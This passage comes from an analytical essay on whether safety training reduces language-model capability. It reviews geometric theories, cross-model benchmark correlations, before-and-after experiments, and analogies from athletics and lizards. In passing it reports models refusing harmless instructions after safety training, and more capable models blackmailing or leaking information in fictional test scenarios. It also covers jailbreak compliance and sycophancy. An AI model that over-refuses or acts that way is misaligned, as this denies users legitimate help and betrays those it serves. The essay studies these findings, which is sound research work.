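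Some evidence supports the packing part of the theory. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the vectors that represent tokens in the output layer fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as the theory assumes. But directions for refusal or mathematics may not behave the same way as vectors for individual tokens.

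*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) goes further and claims that wider models reduce or eliminate the tax. Part of its case is that a negative correlation between benchmark scores turns positive after dividing the scores by model width. This is weak evidence, because dividing two sets of scores by the same varying quantity tends to make them correlate positively even if they are unrelated.

The prediction that some tasks lose more than others is better supported, though it is also easier to satisfy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The model's score on an extraction task stayed within five points of its original value, while its performance fell slightly on a JSON task and severely on a routing task. The preferences were synthetic, and the paper tentatively attributes the uneven losses to the format of the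 replies, not to angles between directions.

Predicting such losses from angles requires more than τ, because the theory gives every capability direction a length of one and so discards how strongly performance responds to movement in that direction. One skill could lose one benchmark point while another at the same angle to safety loses ten.

It is also unclear which angle to measure. The theory covers a single layer, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that directions at right angles can still affect each other elsewhere in the network. Angles also depend on how distance is measured. If equal movements in different directions change the model's behavior by different amounts, Young recommends rescaling the space first, which changes the angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that in some parts of a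 model, the parameters can be rewritten to change the angles without changing any output. An angle measured there depends on how the parameters happen to be written, so it reveals little about what the model does. The main vector passed between layers, where Young's theory can apply, does not have this particular problem.

Safety may not even have a separate direction. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for one. They identified the directions in which alignment training had changed the parameters most. Then they trained the models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful replies, and removed those directions from the resulting update. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping patterns in the models' internal vectors.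 These results suggest that safety and capability are coupled more tightly than they would be by chance. But the measure of overlap is again built from squares, so it doesn't show whether the coupling helps or hurts.

### When independence does not last

Even if safety and a capability start at right angles, training may change the angle between them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about capability training that erodes safety. Training a model on harmless mathematics problems can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. This is puzzling at first, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

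Their explanation is that the path of training bends. They assume that safety is highly sensitive to movement in a few directions in the space of the model's parameters, and that the gradient for the new task initially avoids those directions. As training changes the model, however, the gradient changes too, and it can turn toward the sensitive directions. If *g* is the gradient at the start and ∇g describes how it changes from place to place, the movement after a training time *t* is approximately

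−t · g + (t²/2) · ∇g · g

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, but the second can contribute a lot, and it grows with the square of time. Springer and colleagues also assume that the model starts at a peak of safety. Near a peak, the loss of safety grows with the square of the distance moved, so the loss should grow with the fourth power of time. Under this law, a test early in training would find almost no loss. Training that lowered safety by 0.1 points after 100 steps would lower it by 1.6 points after 200 and 8.1 after 300.

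The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. It approximates the safety loss with an error that can grow as t³, which for small *t* is larger than the t⁴ term that is supposed to remain. The law might hold under stronger assumptions, and the bending doesn't depend on the law.

The experiments test the theory only indirectly. Springer and colleagues confirmed that safety is most sensitive to changes in a small number of directions, but measuring the bending took too much computation, so they calculated how far each finished update had moved a model in those directions. When they trained all the parameters of two small models, this score mostly separated the most damaging datasets from the harmless ones. It did not do so with LoRA, a method that uses less computation and restricts how the parameters can change.

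They describe the erosion as inevitable under their conditions, which need not always hold. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.11 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 before further training, and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

### From lost safety to lost capability

To apply this argument to the capability cost, we have to treat mathematics as the skill at risk and safety training as the possible cause of damage. The reasoning about bending still applies, because it is ordinary calculus and holds for any training whose gradient changes direction. A low tax rate measured before safety training therefore doesn't guarantee a low capability cost after it.

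Results from small networks suggest that this kind of damage is common. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task and then on another, without protecting the first. Nearly 10 percent of the second task's update fell on the 0.06 percent of directions to which the first task was most sensitive, about 160 times what chance would produce. This happened even when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging the sentiment of sentences. Estimates based only on the initial slope, like those in Young's theory, missed most of the damage or predicted an improvement. The overlap was already large in the early steps, so the update did not need to start out independent of the sensitive directions and turn toward them later.

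The assumption that the model starts at a peak carries over less well. It is a reasonable simplification for refusals just after safety training, but it describes mathematics poorly in the middle of post-training, when the model usually still has much to learn. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker version, but it still rules out any direction in which the skill would immediately improve. If mathematics has room to improve, a safety update might improve it, and the sign of the angle matters most. If mathematics is at a peak, its gradient is zero, so Young's capability direction is undefined and only the curvature is left. The two theories describe different situations, and a real model could be in one for mathematics and in the other for history.

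Capabilities may also be harder to disrupt than refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the most sensitive directions, one for each block of parameters, accounted for 49 percent of the total measured sensitivity for refusals and 27 percent for science questions. After training on only 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests complied with as many as 85.7 percent of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by about 10 percent. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a narrow pathway near the model's output, which small changes can disrupt without erasing the knowledge behind it. If so, safety training is less likely to make a broad skill collapse than mathematics training is to make refusals collapse. But the 10 percent fall in accuracy caused by harmless data is still a substantial loss.

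The same experiments show that damage doesn't require opposing gradients. Training examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did about as much harm as those that conflicted most. So a starting angle below 90 degrees may protect a capability less than the table suggests.

Developers can also counteract the drift. The equations of Springer and colleagues describe training on the new task alone, but developers often mix mathematics problems into safety training, and those problems correct the model when its mathematics starts to get worse. Others restrict safety updates to directions that should not affect capabilities, as in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. If the path bends, directions chosen at the start will gradually stop protecting those capabilities. *ASCENT* (2026), a method for the opposite problem of preserving safety while a model learns new tasks, periodically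 recalculates its safety-related directions. If bending also matters for capability, safety training that periodically recalculates its protective directions should lose less capability than training that fixes them at the start, and the difference should grow as training continues.

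## Comparing many models with one another

A simpler way to check whether safety training reduces capability is to test many released models for both safety and capability, and see whether the safer ones are less capable. They are often more capable, but by the covariance formula given earlier, wide differences in developers' resources would produce that pattern whether or not safety training reduces capability.

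Many safety tests also partly measure capability. For example, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions also tests whether it knows the facts. A more capable model will look safer on it even if its developer did no safety training.

### The general capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this overlap across a wide range of safety tests. They use their title, *Safetywashing*, to mean passing off a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects, then combined each model's 12 scores into a single *general capability score*.

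The first step is to rescale each benchmark so that the models' scores on it have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Next comes a search for the weighted sum of the 12 rescaled scores that spreads the models out as much as possible. If *z*ⱼ is a model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's general capability score is

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where the squares of the weights add up to 1

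Statisticians call this sum the *first principal component*. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

This one number captured 70.8 percent of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. Any 12 tests that correlated this strongly would give a similar figure, so it doesn't show that the models have a single underlying ability. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks. If every pair of the 12 had that correlation, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70 percent, of the variance, whatever made them correlate.

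Finally, they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. A rank correlation of +1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean they were reversed.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | +0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.812 |
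| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by a language model | +0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another anonymous model | +0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | +0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | +0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games | −0.530 |
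| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.875 |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. The study included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because many developers treated satisfying users as a form of alignment. But people and judges prefer competent answers, so a developer who cites these two correlations as evidence that safety and capability go together has mostly compared one measure of capability with another.

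The negative correlations are not good evidence of a capability cost either. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and treats lower scores as safer, so a model that knows more biology will tend to look less safe. The jailbreak result is more interesting, with similar correlations for two automated attacks (−0.428 and −0.284), but it fits three different explanations. Heavy refusal training may have weakened some models, the developers of the strongest models in the sample may have put less work into refusals, or the weakest models may have been too incompetent to give a harmful answer even when they tried.

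Ren and colleagues also describe how the *Brier score* can reasonably be used to compare two calibration methods on the same model but is misleading for comparing calibration across many models. The score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be right. It is the sum of a calibration error, which is small if, for example, the model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident, and a second term that is small for highly accurate models. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for calibration error alone. Calibration error was also 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in base models. Post-training may have worsened calibration, which correlations among chat models alone would not have revealed.

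### What newer comparisons have found

The 26 models in that study are now old. Comparisons of newer models have given less consistent results, and whether the correlation is positive or negative depends heavily on the safety test.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity. Its safety scores correlated at only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The paper concludes that capability is largely decoupled from safety, but a correlation near zero can also arise when masking and a real trade-off cancel out, as in the invented figures given earlier.

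In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of the benchmarks. More capable models tended to do better on tests of ethics and worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behavior. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge ranked the models similarly, and this shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. So a safety test and a capability test might correlate partly because the same kind of judge graded both.

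Their data do contain one clear conflict: models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. The covariance formula predicts this if models differ more in how cautious they are than in how well they can tell the two kinds of request apart. A comparison of many models can therefore reveal a trade-off when little else affects both scores. But this trade-off concerns over-refusal, and it doesn't show whether a cautious model has become worse at mathematics.

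Small samples can also make a trade-off appear by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents. With seven models, resisting harmful tasks seemed to conflict with recognizing harmless activity as harmless (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with all 18, leaving out a single developer's models could move the correlation anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

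Wang and colleagues also compared safety with a capability score built from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safety in these scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 across a larger set of 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 across 21 models to +0.34 across 41. Chance could explain both changes.

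AgentHarm, one of the agent benchmarks in the study, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on it among the 18 models and had the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have tried the tasks and failed. A test like this can make safety and capability look opposed when the less capable models are just bad at causing harm.

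### Correcting for general ability

If general ability hides the trade-off, an obvious remedy is to remove the effect of general ability statistically and look at what is left. Desai and colleagues suggest doing this by subtracting the first principal component from each benchmark. Biologists have tried similar corrections on data from decathletes and have argued about the results for more than twenty years.

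In 2002, a team of biologists examined the best performances of 600 world-class decathletes, who compete in ten events, and found that athletes who did well in one event tended to do well in the others. One would instead expect good sprinters to be poor distance runners, because sprinting depends on fast muscle fibers that tire quickly, while running 1,500 meters depends on slower fibers that keep going.

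The team suspected that differences in overall quality were hiding the trade-offs. Among the 133 athletes with more than 8,000 points, the correlation between speed over 100 meters and speed over 1,500 meters was −0.21. The team then used all 600 athletes to calculate *partial correlations*, which compare two events after allowing for performance in the others. In this analysis, sprinting and shot put were each negatively correlated with performance in the 1,500 meters. Athletes with an unusually strong best event also tended to have a weaker average (correlation −0.37).

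*Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon* (Kenny, Sprevak and colleagues, 2005) disputed this interpretation. According to *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance* (Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues, 2026), the 2005 paper argued that top decathletes do uniformly well and that all ten events are positively correlated. In 2015, two critics argued on more technical grounds that the corrections themselves could produce misleading results.

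To score above 8,000 points, a mediocre sprinter must be very good at something else, so strengths and weaknesses within that group will tend to offset each other even if the underlying skills are unrelated. *Survival of the Fastest* (Calsbeek and Careau, 2019), which analyzed 149,291 results from Ironman triathlons, has the same problem. When all finishing times were pooled, athletes who were faster in one discipline were faster in the others. Among athletes who finished within the same hour, faster cyclists were generally slower runners, except in the fastest group. The paper interprets this as a trade-off that differences in quality had masked, but at least part of the negative correlation is arithmetic. If two athletes both finish in twelve and a half hours and one cycled 20 minutes faster, that athlete must have lost about 20 minutes elsewhere. Comparing only language models with the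 same overall rating would have the same effect if the rating rewarded both safety and skill.

Subtracting an average causes similar trouble. Suppose an athlete has *k* scores that are unrelated to each other and equally variable, each with variance σ². To remove general ability, a researcher subtracts the athlete's own average, X̄, from every score. Each score makes up one *k*th of the average, so its covariance with the average is σ²/k, and the variance of the average is also σ²/k. For any two events,

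Cov(X₁ − X̄, X₂ − X̄) = 0 − σ²/k − σ²/k + σ²/k = −σ²/k

Var(X₁ − X̄) = σ² − 2σ²/k + σ²/k = σ²(k − 1)/k

Dividing the first by the second gives a correlation of −1/(k − 1). For ten events that is −0.11, even though the original scores were unrelated. This happens because an athlete's deviations from their own average must add up to zero, so scoring above that average in one event means scoring below it in others. With only two scores, the correlation is always −1. A researcher who gave each language model one safety score and one capability score, then subtracted their average from each, would find a perfect trade-off in any data.

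Removing the first principal component has much the same effect. The critics simulated 2,500 sets of athletes whose true correlations they knew. After they removed the component, their estimates of these correlations were too low by 0.11 on average. Partial correlations, the method behind the main results of 2002, were too high by 0.10 on average, so bias doesn't explain why some of them were negative. But their errors had a standard deviation of 0.22, which makes any single estimate hard to trust.

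The critics preferred an older method, with an adjustment that removed nearly all the bias in their simulations. They applied it to the personal bests of 611 American college decathletes. Before correction, all 45 correlations between events were positive, from 0.20 to 0.84. After correction, most were between −0.1 and 0.1, and the correlation between the 100 meters and the 1,500 meters was −0.07. They estimated that a change in physique that made an average college decathlete 42.7 seconds faster at 1,500 meters, enough to reach the top few percent, would slow the 100 meters by 0.064 seconds. That could lose the athlete a place or two in a championship final, but it is a much weaker conflict than muscle fibers seemed to imply.

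For language models, the size of the subtraction problem depends on the number of benchmarks. If Desai and colleagues removed a component to which 48 unrelated benchmarks contributed equally, the false correlation would be only about −0.02, though it would be stronger for benchmarks with more weight. Ren and colleagues built their score from capability benchmarks alone, so comparing it with a safety benchmark avoids the problem.

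The critics' more basic objection matters more for measuring how much capability safety training removes. General ability in athletes comes partly from outside influences, such as diet and coaching, and partly from physical traits that help in every event. A researcher looking for trade-offs in how the body works should remove only the effects of the outside influences. The first principal component mixes the two, with no way to separate them.

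A general capability score likewise reflects both a developer's resources and any effect of safety training. Suppose a model would score 80 on every benchmark without safety training but scores 77 with it. A developer with fewer resources makes a model that scores 77 without safety training. A researcher who matches models on general capability will pair these two, see that the first is much safer and equally capable, and conclude that safety training did not reduce capability. It lowered the first model's score by three points, but matching hid the loss. Matching hides more of the damage when safety training harms a broader range of capabilities.

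A better comparison would match models on something fixed before safety training began, such as the compute used in pretraining. Ren and colleagues could find or estimate training compute for 21 of their 26 models. Models matched this way would still differ in their data and their developers' skill.

### Following one athlete, or one model, over time

Repeated measurements avoid the subtraction problem. If an athlete competes many times, a researcher can subtract the athlete's average in the 100 meters from each 100-meter result and do the same for the shot put. Because each event has its own average, the subtraction doesn't create a correlation between unrelated results. The researcher can then calculate a *between-case correlation* from the athletes' averages, which shows whether athletes who usually throw farther also usually run more slowly. A *within-case correlation* uses the deviations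 from those averages, and shows whether an athlete who throws farther than usual in a competition also tends to run more slowly than usual in it.

*Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'* (Careau and Wilson, 2017) separated differences between athletes from variation within each athlete, using 1,369 elite decathletes and heptathletes who had competed in 6,418 competitions. It found strong trade-offs between athletes, among throwing, jumping and running. *The behaviour–performance continuum* (Careau, Agnani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlations within athletes were positive. An athlete who is fitter or healthier than usual does better at everything, which can hide a trade-off that comes from body shape. One might expect the opposite pattern, with trade-offs appearing within athletes and differences in quality masking them between athletes.

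*Of Uberfleas and Krakens* (Careau and Wilson, 2017) illustrates this possibility with an imaginary population of giant squid that swim and sink ships. The strongest squid are the slowest swimmers, but any squid that gets into better condition becomes both stronger and faster.

The decathlon results are still debatable. Careau and Wilson studied only elite athletes, so the objection about the 8,000-point group may apply to their between-athlete trade-offs. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a different model to 8,668 decathlons by 1,007 athletes. They found that a faster 100 meters was associated with a slower 1,500 meters after adjusting for age, the athlete's usual level and the events in between. They warn that the association may not be causal, and that specialists who do badly in most events rarely appear in such data.

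A researcher could compare successive versions of the same language model and check whether a version that is safer than average for its series is also less capable than average. But a new version is usually trained with better data, more computing power and improved methods. All of these can raise safety and capability together, so a positive correlation within a series wouldn't rule out that safety training reduces capability. Scores may also differ between versions because the developer changed its refusal policy or gave the model more time to reason, or because old benchmark questions leaked into the new training data.

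No published study appears to have separated the two correlations across successive versions of models. The closest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who studied six developers with at least four models each. Within a developer's models, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, and its sign varied between developers. But each developer had few models, and these differed in many ways besides safety training. Models from different developers with similar capability scores also differed considerably in safety. We would expect this if safety training had little effect on MMLU and GPQA scores, or if some developers had enough resources to make up for any lost capability.

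*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests ten models in ten languages, so each model can be compared with itself across languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher scores on a multilingual version of MMLU went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. So models were not noticeably more or less safe in the languages where they were unusually capable. But a model's strength in a language depends largely on how much of that language was in its pretraining data, so this result doesn't show how much capability safety training removed.

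*Checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during a training run, are closer to repeated measurements of one model because they share the same architecture and pretraining. But if the run mixes safety examples with mathematics problems in fixed proportions, the safety and mathematics scores will probably rise together, and their correlation will reflect only that both were improving. Looking at the change from each checkpoint to the next removes the shared trend, but these changes may be too small to distinguish from random variation in the scores. Checkpoints are most useful when the amount of safety training between them varies and little else does.

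## Testing a model before and after safety training

Biologists can rule out masking by changing how much randomly chosen animals reproduce. In *Severe Costs of Reproduction Persist in Anolis Lizards*, Cox and Calsbeek did this with brown anoles, small lizards they caught in the Bahamas. They randomly assigned 382 adult females to one of two operations. They removed the ovaries from 194 of them. The other 188 had a sham operation, with the same anesthetic and incision, but kept their ovaries and went on laying eggs. Cox and Calsbeek released each lizard where they had caught it and later searched the site for survivors.

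| Period | Survival without ovaries | Survival after sham operation |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding season | 53% | 34% |
| Following winter | 45% | 23% |
| Whole year | 24% | 8% |

A survey of untouched lizards could easily have missed this cost. Female anoles lay one egg at a time, so a survey can't compare large clutches with small ones, and a female that lays more often than her neighbors may be better fed. Cox and Calsbeek assigned the operations at random, so well-fed females were as likely to have one as the other. The sham operation also let them check whether the surgery itself did harm. Lizards that had the sham operation survived the breeding season about as well as untouched lizards nearby (36 percent against 37 percent in 2007, and 33 against 32 in 2008).

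The experiment still changed more than egg-laying, because removing the ovaries also removes hormones. Females without those hormones may fight and mate less, which could give them more time to feed and expose them less to predators. Cox and Calsbeek removed only the eggs from another group to isolate the burden of carrying an egg. Those lizards ran roughly a tenth faster and lasted roughly a tenth longer on a treadmill.

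When a language model is tested before and after safety training, both versions share the same pretraining, so differences between developers cannot mask a loss. But the usual test has no control for the effects of further training in general. Scores might fall because any further training on a narrow set of examples disturbs a model, or rise because the examples happen to teach something useful. A suitable control would be a copy of the original model given the same amount of training on examples unrelated to safety.

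### Early results with human feedback

The first large before-and-after results came from training with human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT lowered its scores on two reading comprehension tests, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and French-to-English translation. They then mixed the feedback updates with updates that made the original pretraining text more likely. This greatly reduced the losses, and human raters liked the replies as much as before, so much of the loss came from the specific training method. The added updates require more computation, which may have replaced part of the loss in accuracy.

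Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that small models got worse on a wide variety of tests after feedback training. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tasks when the prompt had no examples and stayed level when it had a few. A likely reason is that the training taught the large models to infer what a task required, which a few examples also make clear. That would help users, but it's different from gaining knowledge or skill.

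Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared many ways of reducing the loss and found that a simple one, *model averaging*, worked particularly well. It blends the parameters of the model before and after feedback training:

blended model = (1 − α) × model before + α × model after

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend's *reward* (its score from the judge used in feedback training) rises, and the blend usually loses some of its old abilities. Plotting reward against those abilities gives a curve. Lin and colleagues improved the curve further in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by choosing different values of α for different layers.

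A curve is more informative than a pair of scores because it lets researchers compare two methods at the same level of reward. Otherwise, a method might appear to preserve ability only because it changed the model less.

None of these three studies isolates the effect of safety training. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' prompts were ordinary customer requests, such as writing and brainstorming. Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together and found some tension between them. The helpfulness data could have raised their large models' scores by more than the harmlessness data lowered them.

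### A large loss in reasoning models

The experiments in *Safety Tax* come closer, because the added training consisted only of harmful requests and safe replies. Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it five times on the same 1,000 examples.

They trained two versions of the model, each on a different set of examples. In one set, the chain of thought was always the same short sentence declining to answer, followed by a refusal. The other set came from a dataset published in *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and its replies reasoned at length about the request before refusing.

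| Test | Before safety training | After short refusals | After reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 40.00 | 13.33 | 30.00 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 |
| MATH-500 | 91.60 | 48.80 | 87.40 |
| Average accuracy | 63.40 | 32.49 | 56.31 |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

Training s1.1-32B on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut its average accuracy by about half. Its accuracy fell below the 40.76 average of the ordinary Qwen model from which other researchers had built it. Safety training therefore did more than undo the benefit of reasoning training. A plausible explanation is that the model learned from 5,000 examples to stop after one sentence of thought and began to do the same with mathematics problems. Comparing the length of its reasoning on those problems before and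 after safety training would test this.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, and training on short refusals lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. Training one of them, LIMO, on reasoned refusals lowered its accuracy from 49.49 to 41.41 percent without making it safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. This result is harder to call a trade-off and looks like damage from further training in general, which a control model trained for the same amount of time on data unrelated to safety would have measured.

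### Why the SafeChain team found gains

Jiang and colleagues had reported that the same kind of data preserved reasoning and sometimes improved it. They had a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model write five replies to each of 50,000 requests, and kept a request only if an automatic classifier judged all five replies safe. They then trained two smaller DeepSeek reasoning models on one reply to each of the roughly 40,000 remaining requests. The average score on six mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 53.6 to 58.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 54.3 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

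These gains are weaker evidence than they look. The smaller model's HumanEval score rose from 39.0 to 63.4 after safety training, but it rose almost as much, to 62.2, when Jiang and colleagues instead trained the model on replies from GPT-3.5, an older model that does not reason at length. That training clearly damaged the model, since its score on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, fell from 39.3 to 14.5. Sun and colleagues tested the same original model on HumanEval and got 89.6. The starting score of 39.0 probably reflects the test settings or the format of the answers more than the model's programming ability, and safety training may have partly fixed a formatting problem.

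Nearly all the rest of the average gain came from AIME 2024 and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. On the short AIME exam, one model went from 16.7 to 43.3 and the other from 40.0 to 33.3. Changes on the other three tests ranged from a 3.4-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. These results are fair evidence that the training did little harm, but they only weakly support the idea that it helped.

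The two teams also trained their models differently. More than half of the requests in the full SafeChain dataset are harmless, and its replies answer them, while Huang and colleagues picked out 1,000 harmful requests. Huang's team also used a *learning rate* five times higher, so each update changed the parameters more. Their models went through 5,000 examples in total, compared with 80,000 for the SafeChain models, so the SafeChain models' smaller loss of capability did not come from less training.

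The source of the training data may also matter. Jiang and colleagues trained two models on the SafeChain replies, which were written by a close relative of both. One of the three models Huang and colleagues used was also a close relative of the model that wrote those replies, and it lost only one point on GPQA after training on reasoned refusals. They suggest that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself.

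Accounting for safety also shrinks the disagreement. On one set of harmful requests, the SafeChain data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe replies from 36.4 to 53.4 percent, while the damaging GPT-3.5 replies raised it to 95.2 percent. The related model that lost one point on GPQA still gave harmful answers 42.1 percent of the time, down from 50.7. With a gentle training recipe, the SafeChain data changes a model only modestly, so the small loss of capability is not surprising.

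Huang and colleagues showed that safety training can badly damage reasoning, and that the form of the refusals strongly affects how much. Their training procedure is too crude to show how much reasoning ability commercial models lose. Its final stage uses only harmful requests, without mathematics problems to maintain existing skills or harmless requests to teach the model when to answer. Huang and colleagues call it a simplified pipeline and say their findings may not hold for reinforcement learning. They also quote DeepSeek's account of making R1, in which a late stage of reinforcement learning trained helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

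### Four attempts to avoid the loss

Other researchers have tried to make models safer without reducing their capabilities. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict the directions in which safety training can change a model. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, make the change simpler. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* rewrites the safety examples, and Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning on both safety and reasoning.

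The table shows one favorable result for each. "Plain safety training" is a simpler method that the same researchers used for comparison.

| Method | Model and test | Before | After plain safety training | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted directions (Niu) | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K school mathematics | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| Low-rank updates (Mou) | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
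| Rewritten examples | s1.1-7B, average of four tests | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Verifiable rewards (Sun) | DeepSeek R1 7B, average of five tests | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |

**Restricted directions.** Each layer of a model multiplies its input by matrices of parameters. Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 problems in common sense, mathematics and programming through the original model and recorded the inputs to each matrix. If *W* is one of these matrices, *K* holds the recorded inputs and Δ is the change made by safety training, the new output is

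(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

When ΔK is zero, the output for those inputs stays the same. Niu and colleagues therefore remove the parts of each safety update that would change this output. They also allow changes in directions that barely affect the output for the sample problems, because few directions have exactly no effect in practice.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests from one benchmark fell from 13.8 to 0.5 percent, and none of seven capability scores dropped by more than 0.04 points. The same reinforcement learning without the restriction also made the model safe, but the model lost a good deal of ability. Adding the usual penalty for diverging from the original model protected ability but lost much of the safety. So the method works better than training the model less.

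The main exception is AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares replies to everyday instructions and the Llama model fell from 96.15 to 93.23. Unnecessary caution is most likely to show on everyday instructions, and none of the paper's seven safety and seven capability benchmarks tests over-refusal directly. The trade-off also reappears with a larger sample of problems. Going from 500 to 2,000 preserved more ability but made the model less safe, because fewer directions remained free. The angle-based theory would predict this if safety and capability overlap somewhat.

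Mou and colleagues used LoRA to train models on 4,000 harmful prompts paired with safe replies. LoRA freezes the original parameters and learns a small addition to each matrix. In their main experiments the addition has *rank* 8, so it responds to only eight directions in its input, whereas full training can change how a layer responds to every direction.

Full training and LoRA both made Llama 3.1 8B much safer. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the success rate fell from 18.3 percent to nearly zero with full training and to 0.45 percent with LoRA. But full training also cut the model's MMLU score from 54.48 to 9.34. Random guessing on this multiple-choice exam gives about 25, so forgotten facts cannot explain a score of 9. Mou and colleagues examined the replies and found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. When they added 12,000 general examples to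 full training, the score was 63.41, higher than before safety training, so most of the drop apparently came from over-refusal rather than lost ability.

LoRA did less well on Mistral 7B, where the MMLU score fell from 56.81 to 53.36 and the conversation score by 5 percent. The experiments also did not include reasoning models. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) recommends LoRA for those models, arguing that full training changes the model in many directions that are unnecessary for safety and can disturb reasoning.

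As an approximate control, Mou and colleagues also used LoRA to train the Llama model on 4,000 examples about finance and, separately, on 4,000 about programming. Both lowered its general performance more than the safety examples did. Some of what researchers call a safety tax may therefore be the ordinary loss from training a finished model on one narrow subject.

**Rewritten examples.** *Distribution-Grounded Refinement* builds on the idea that training on unfamiliar text causes the capability loss. The researchers have the model restate each safety example in its own words, including the reasoning and the final answer. They replace restatements that run too long or comment on the task with the original text, then train the model on the resulting set.

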